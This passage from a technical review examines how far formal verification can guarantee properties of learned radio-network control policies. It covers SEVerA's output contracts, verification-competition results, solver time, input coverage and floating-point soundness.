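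The search takes a lot of computation. For the humanoid, it took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or an estimated 10,900 hours on one core, while competing methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Control traffic would require far more computation, because each test would need millions of scenarios without a failure. An updated policy needs a new test, but the program could start from the difficult scenarios it has already collected.

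### Contracts that hold for any weights

Except for the sign restriction, the methods above check one particular set of weights. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves properties that hold for every possible set of weights. In this system, a language model writes a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program calls other models, which may be language models or small neural networks. Each call has a contract, which states what the inputs must satisfy and what the output will then satisfy. At run time, a checker tests each output against the contract. If the output fails, the program can call the model again and include the reason for the failure. After a fixed number of failures, the program uses a fallback that Dafny has already verified.

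One of these contracts applies to a small neural network that must return a number between l and u. The fallback moves any number outside the range to the nearer limit. For a slice, l could be the number of blocks b(x) that the slice needs and u the number of free blocks, free(x). If N(x) is the network's proposal, the allocation is

min(max(b(x), N(x)), free(x)).

A network without randomness would give the same answer if asked again, so the program should go straight to the fallback.

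The proof has two cases. If the checker accepts an output, that output satisfies the contract, because that is what the checker tests. If it accepts none, the fallback is used, and the fallback satisfies the contract. Neither case depends on the weights, so retraining cannot invalidate the proof. But the contract requires b(x) ≤ free(x), and Dafny rejects a program that makes the call without ensuring this. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance what should happen when the slice needs more blocks than are free.

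A shield gives the same kind of guarantee for a single action. In SEVerA, the verifier also uses the contracts to prove properties of the larger program. In an example from the paper, the program has to estimate an unknown function f from noisy data. The researchers know in advance that f(x) is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. One candidate program returns

f(x) = a · x^d,

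where neural networks choose a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. Above 1, x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Multiplying by a number of at least 1 cannot break either limit, so every choice the networks can make is acceptable. Training then chose a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true function, √(1.23x). Dafny rejected another candidate, ax + b with both numbers between 0 and 1, which could return 0 for every x.

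This approach works for a property if a program can check it from the current input and one proposed output, and if every permitted input has an acceptable fallback. Power limits, minimum allocations and the admission of emergency calls qualify when the network can satisfy them. The 30-minute radar rule also qualifies if the input includes the timer, as does the exposure budget if the input includes the running total.

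A program that checks the policy's output can limit how much the allocation changes from one decision to the next, because it can store the previous allocation. It cannot enforce robustness, which compares the current decision with one the policy would have made for a different input. It also cannot guarantee the share of messages that arrive on time, because that share depends on the channel as well as the output.

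A program that always uses its fallback satisfies every contract but gains nothing from learning. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also train the models to satisfy their contracts directly. In their experiments, the programs never violated a constraint and outperformed the alternatives, completing, for example, 97% of a set of program-verification tasks, compared with 86.9% for the best competing system. Ruling out bad programs early apparently helped the search. None of the tasks involved controlling a network, where frequent use of the fallback could reduce performance. SEVerA's proofs also assume that the checkers and other library functions are correct.

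### Comparing the five approaches

| Approach | Guarantee | Effect on performance | Work at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | None in itself, but solvers settle more queries | Almost none for Pensieve | All queries again, with fewer timeouts |
| Bounds during training | Proof for the moments certified, at most 71% in C3's tests | Shorter delays, with up to 7.5% less bandwidth used | Slower retraining and new certificates |
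| Decision tree | Covers the tree only, and depends on the model of its surroundings | 4.4 points fewer complete captures by the drones | A new tree and a new check, 52 minutes for five drones |
| Search with statistical tests | At most 1% failures in simulation, with 99% confidence | From slightly better to about a third worse than the best competitor | A new test, and a new search if it fails |
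| Output contract | Proof for every output and all weights | Better results in SEVerA's tasks | None, unless the contract or the surrounding program changes |

Output contracts are the best starting point for a radio policy that changes often, because the most important limits then need no new proof after retraining. The other methods can cover what the contracts do not. Training with bounds could reduce the need for the fallback, and a small network with a single output would simplify the remaining proofs about robustness and monotonicity. Like Aurora, a version of CMARS built this way would not need a separate query for each pair of actions. Four queries might replace the 420, one for each monotonicity property and two for robustness. Each query would cover more cases, so it could take longer. Zangooei and colleagues did not test such a version.

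## The distance between verifiable and deployed policies

Output contracts and shields work without any proof about the neural network. The other methods need solvers to prove something about it, and the neural networks that solvers can handle are very different from the models now planned for radio control. There is little public evidence about learned control in live wireless networks, so the right-hand column of the table mostly describes proposals.

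| | What solvers have handled | What networks use or may use |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,191 to 103,174 parameters in the agents that Zangooei and colleagues checked | Up to 7 billion in a language model that places services |
| Architecture | Layers of ReLU neurons with a fixed number of inputs | Also graph networks, transformers and language-model agents |
| Time | Up to 35 hours for one property of one slice agent | A new version whenever performance declines |
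| Coverage | Most queries over the middle of each input's range, fewer over the full range | The full operating region |
| Arithmetic | Mostly exact numbers | A limited number of digits |

### Size and architecture

CMARS, the slice allocator, has at most 3,742 parameters. Aurora has 34,433 in the version that Zangooei and colleagues verified, and the larger Pensieve has 103,174. According to Zangooei and colleagues, networking agents can be this small partly because their inputs are already meaningful quantities such as delay or throughput, whereas an image model has to extract meaning from raw pixels. The agents also choose among few actions, because learning gets harder as the number of actions grows. Pensieve has 6 actions, and FIRM, which allocates computing resources to software services, has 15.

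Some newer designs give up these advantages. The number of users, neighbouring cells and slices changes constantly, but a network like CMARS has a fixed number of inputs. Lu and colleagues therefore also survey graph networks, which represent cells and users as connected points, and set-based models, which accept a list of any length. They cover transformers that process sequences of network measurements, and language models that act as policies, as well. A variable number of users makes verification harder, because a proof for 20 users does not cover 21. The engineer has to repeat the proof for every number up to the cell's maximum, or find one proof that covers them all.

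Few tools are ready for these architectures. Marzari and colleagues compare verification methods, nearly all of which apply to plain layered or convolutional networks. The only method they list for transformers covers robustness but not safety, and they mark it as not ready for reinforcement-learning policies. They list none for graph networks, although the latest version of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can analyse some.

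Language-model agents are further still from a proof. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, propose putting a language model or a similar reasoning engine in the slower RIC. About once a minute it would set policies such as each slice's share, which faster controllers would then refine. They call formal stability guarantees challenging in O-RAN, because the control loops run at different speeds and each controller has incomplete information. Their framework instead admits a change only if six quantities stay within limits:

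- the computing and signalling budget used;
- the number of cells or block groups affected;
- the recent rate of changes;
- the predicted risk of an SLA violation;
- the uncertainty of the decision;
- a score for how consistent the explanation is.

A program can count the first three and enforce those limits exactly. The last three are estimates, so a change can pass the test and still cause a violation.

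Solvers can still do something useful under this division of work. If a small policy in the faster RIC makes the final allocation, an engineer can treat the language model's guidance as one more input and verify the policy for every permitted value of that input. A proof of the slice's floor would then hold for any permitted guidance, without verifying the language model's billions of parameters.

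### What competition solvers can settle

The annual verification competition is the broadest source of evidence on what general-purpose solvers can do. It had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The table gives the best result on four of the benchmarks, from the report by Ladner and colleagues.

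| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6, over the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5, over small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072, close to a given image | 160 of 200 |

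The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Solvers settled almost every query about the image generators, where only five inputs vary, but had more trouble with much smaller classifiers, where thousands of pixels vary. CMARS has few parameters, but its queries let 19 inputs vary over wide ranges and compare two copies of the network.

A network's size can still affect how often verification finishes in time. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of queries for one of these networks and 14.3% for a wider version. For another pair, which had to tolerate larger changes to the image, the rate was about 1.3% at both widths. The competition used 60 of the benchmark's queries, deliberately including a high share of slow ones, and the best tool settled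 38.

An operator will probably settle fewer than 94% of the queries about its own policy, because the competition's participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and developers may tune their tools to them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the competition that indicates what a non-specialist could achieve, settled 1,551 queries, or 46%. Progress from year to year is also hard to measure because the set of benchmarks changes. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to measure it.

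The competition's two vision transformers show how far solvers are from verifying language models. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads, so a language model with 7 billion parameters is over 90,000 times as large. They were kept small because transformers are hard to verify, and they use batch normalisation instead of the standard layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

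Another benchmark includes a language model but leaves it out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The solver checks only the classifier, over boxes that contain the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. If a new rewording produces numbers outside the box, the proof does not cover it. A radio policy that used a language model to read an operator's instructions would have the same weakness, unless the proof covered every value the language model could output.

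None of the benchmarks concerns radio control. The closest is a set of networks for computer systems, including five that choose video quality. Its developers had to adapt some of the original designs. In a learned database index, for example, one network's output selects which network runs next. This switch is inconvenient for solvers or unsupported, so the developers trained a single larger network to do the same job. An engineer who simplifies a radio policy in this way has to deploy the simplified version, because the proof does not cover the original.

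### Time

Each query has a time limit of 600 seconds. For a version of CMARS with 30 allocations, running the 105 queries for one monotonicity property sequentially therefore takes up to 17.5 hours, and running the 210 queries for robustness takes up to 35 hours.

These are upper limits, since many queries finish early, but timeouts alone can take hours. Gurobi spent 2.8 hours on the 17 robustness queries it left undecided for the three-layer version, and Marabou spent 15.7 hours on the 94 queries it left undecided for the two-layer version.

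An operator could run all 210 at once and finish in ten minutes, but this would need 5,880 threads if each run used 28, as Zangooei and colleagues did with Gurobi.

Whether this is fast enough depends on how often the policy changes. The 70 hours needed to verify all three properties are acceptable for a monthly update, but a daily update would keep three machines busy. If 1,000 base stations each fine-tuned their own copy every day, the operator would need about 2,900 machines. Reusing earlier proofs can reduce this number when the updates are small.

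The number of queries also grows roughly with the square of the number of allocations. A 100 MHz 5G carrier commonly has 273 resource blocks. If a policy like CMARS could choose any number from 1 to 273, and the tolerance were scaled in proportion, one monotonicity property would require 8,128 queries. At 600 seconds each, they would take about eight weeks. A network with a single output would avoid this growth, although each query might take longer.

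### Coverage

As with Aurora, a proof over part of each input's range leaves out more than a reader would expect from the percentage. Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve over 60%, 80% and 100% of each input's range. The solvers settled most queries at 60% and 80% but left many more undecided at 100%, especially for robustness.

Six of Pensieve's 25 inputs only list the available picture qualities, and the researchers assumed that every quality was always available. Restricting each of the other 19 inputs to 80% of its range leaves about 1.4% of the possible combinations. Restricting each to 60% leaves about 0.006%.

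The excluded situations may also be the most important ones. The restriction cuts off both ends of each range, so 60% of a range from 0 to 1 means 0.2 to 0.8. For a slice policy, the ends include the weakest signals, longest queues and fullest cells. A floor for control traffic matters most in these situations, but a proof over the middle of each range doesn't cover them.

Many combinations never occur in practice, so 1.4% of the combinations may still cover a much larger share of ordinary operation. It is better to exclude impossible combinations directly, for example by adding the condition that the blocks in use and the free blocks add up to the total. The framework that Zangooei and colleagues use accepts linear conditions like this, which shrink the region without removing any real situation and prevent counterexamples that could never happen.

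### Arithmetic

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program, which computes with floating-point numbers. The record of a proof should therefore name the policy's weights and the hardware and software that run it. An operator that uses several kinds of base station may need to consider each kind separately. For a small policy, fixed-point arithmetic is a promising alternative, because its rounding error has a known bound that the proof can include.

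### What researchers check in practice

Verification is rare even where it is feasible with solvers. Lu and colleagues describe direct verification of neural xApps as less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour. Marzari and colleagues find that, for learned policies in general, the most mature methods check single decisions. Methods that cover behaviour over time take much more computation and usually need a simplified model of the system.

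Tools also limit which properties an engineer can state. For small policies, solvers can check how the output varies when the input changes and whether the output stays within fixed limits. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues write that current formal methods can verify only the first, which is too pessimistic for policies of this size. But a limit that depends on the input, such as a minimum output that rises when the signal weakens, has been awkward to express. One competition benchmark works around this with added connections that copy the network's inputs to its output, where the older query format could refer to them.

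For systems that interpret requests and turn them into network decisions, often with a language model, the evidence is weaker still. *SoK* reviews 139 groups of papers on such systems and distinguishes three kinds of check:

| Check | Groups that report it |
|---|---|
| The output has the right format | 71 |
| The decision is correct for the task | 133 |
| The network reached the intended state | 54 |
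| All three, reported separately | 9 |

An outcome check on the network's final state examines one decision after it has taken effect. It provides much less assurance than a proof, yet most of the groups do not report doing such a check. The figure of 54 is approximate because the two researchers who classified the papers agreed on this item only 42% of the time before discussing their answers.

Most claims about speed also lack support. Fifty groups claim that their system fits a control loop or time limit, but only four report a measurement that matches the claim. Measuring isolated requests is not enough, because requests can queue. In one of the review's tests, every decision met a 10-second limit when requests arrived one at a time, but none did when about five arrived per second.

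### Where the gap has narrowed

The new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, was adopted quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in this format, and the tools could read most of them. The competition also included 50 queries about monotonicity in the aircraft networks, available only in the new format. Future comparisons like those for CMARS should therefore need less custom work.

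AI has also made verifiers faster to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the organisers counted no wrong answers from it.

AI can also help produce verified software. In SEVerA, for example, a language model writes programs, and Dafny's built-in verifier then checks them.

In a radio network, this could reduce the work of verifying shields and fallback controllers. A shield's rule may be a single line, but it depends on other code that reads measurements, keeps timers and delivers commands. The earlier proof about human exposure to radio waves, for example, assumed that a program adds up the transmitted energy correctly. An operator could have that program written and verified in the same way. The program's proof would remain valid after each policy update as long as the program and its assumptions stayed the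 same.

These proofs do not cover neural weights. Programmers can usually explain why their code works, and a proof can follow that explanation. Training produces weights without one, so a solver still has to search for a proof by computing bounds and splitting cases.

Software proofs also hold only under certain conditions. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error might hold only if the program runs as a single thread. An xApp that handles reports from several base stations in parallel would need a proof that covers multiple threads.
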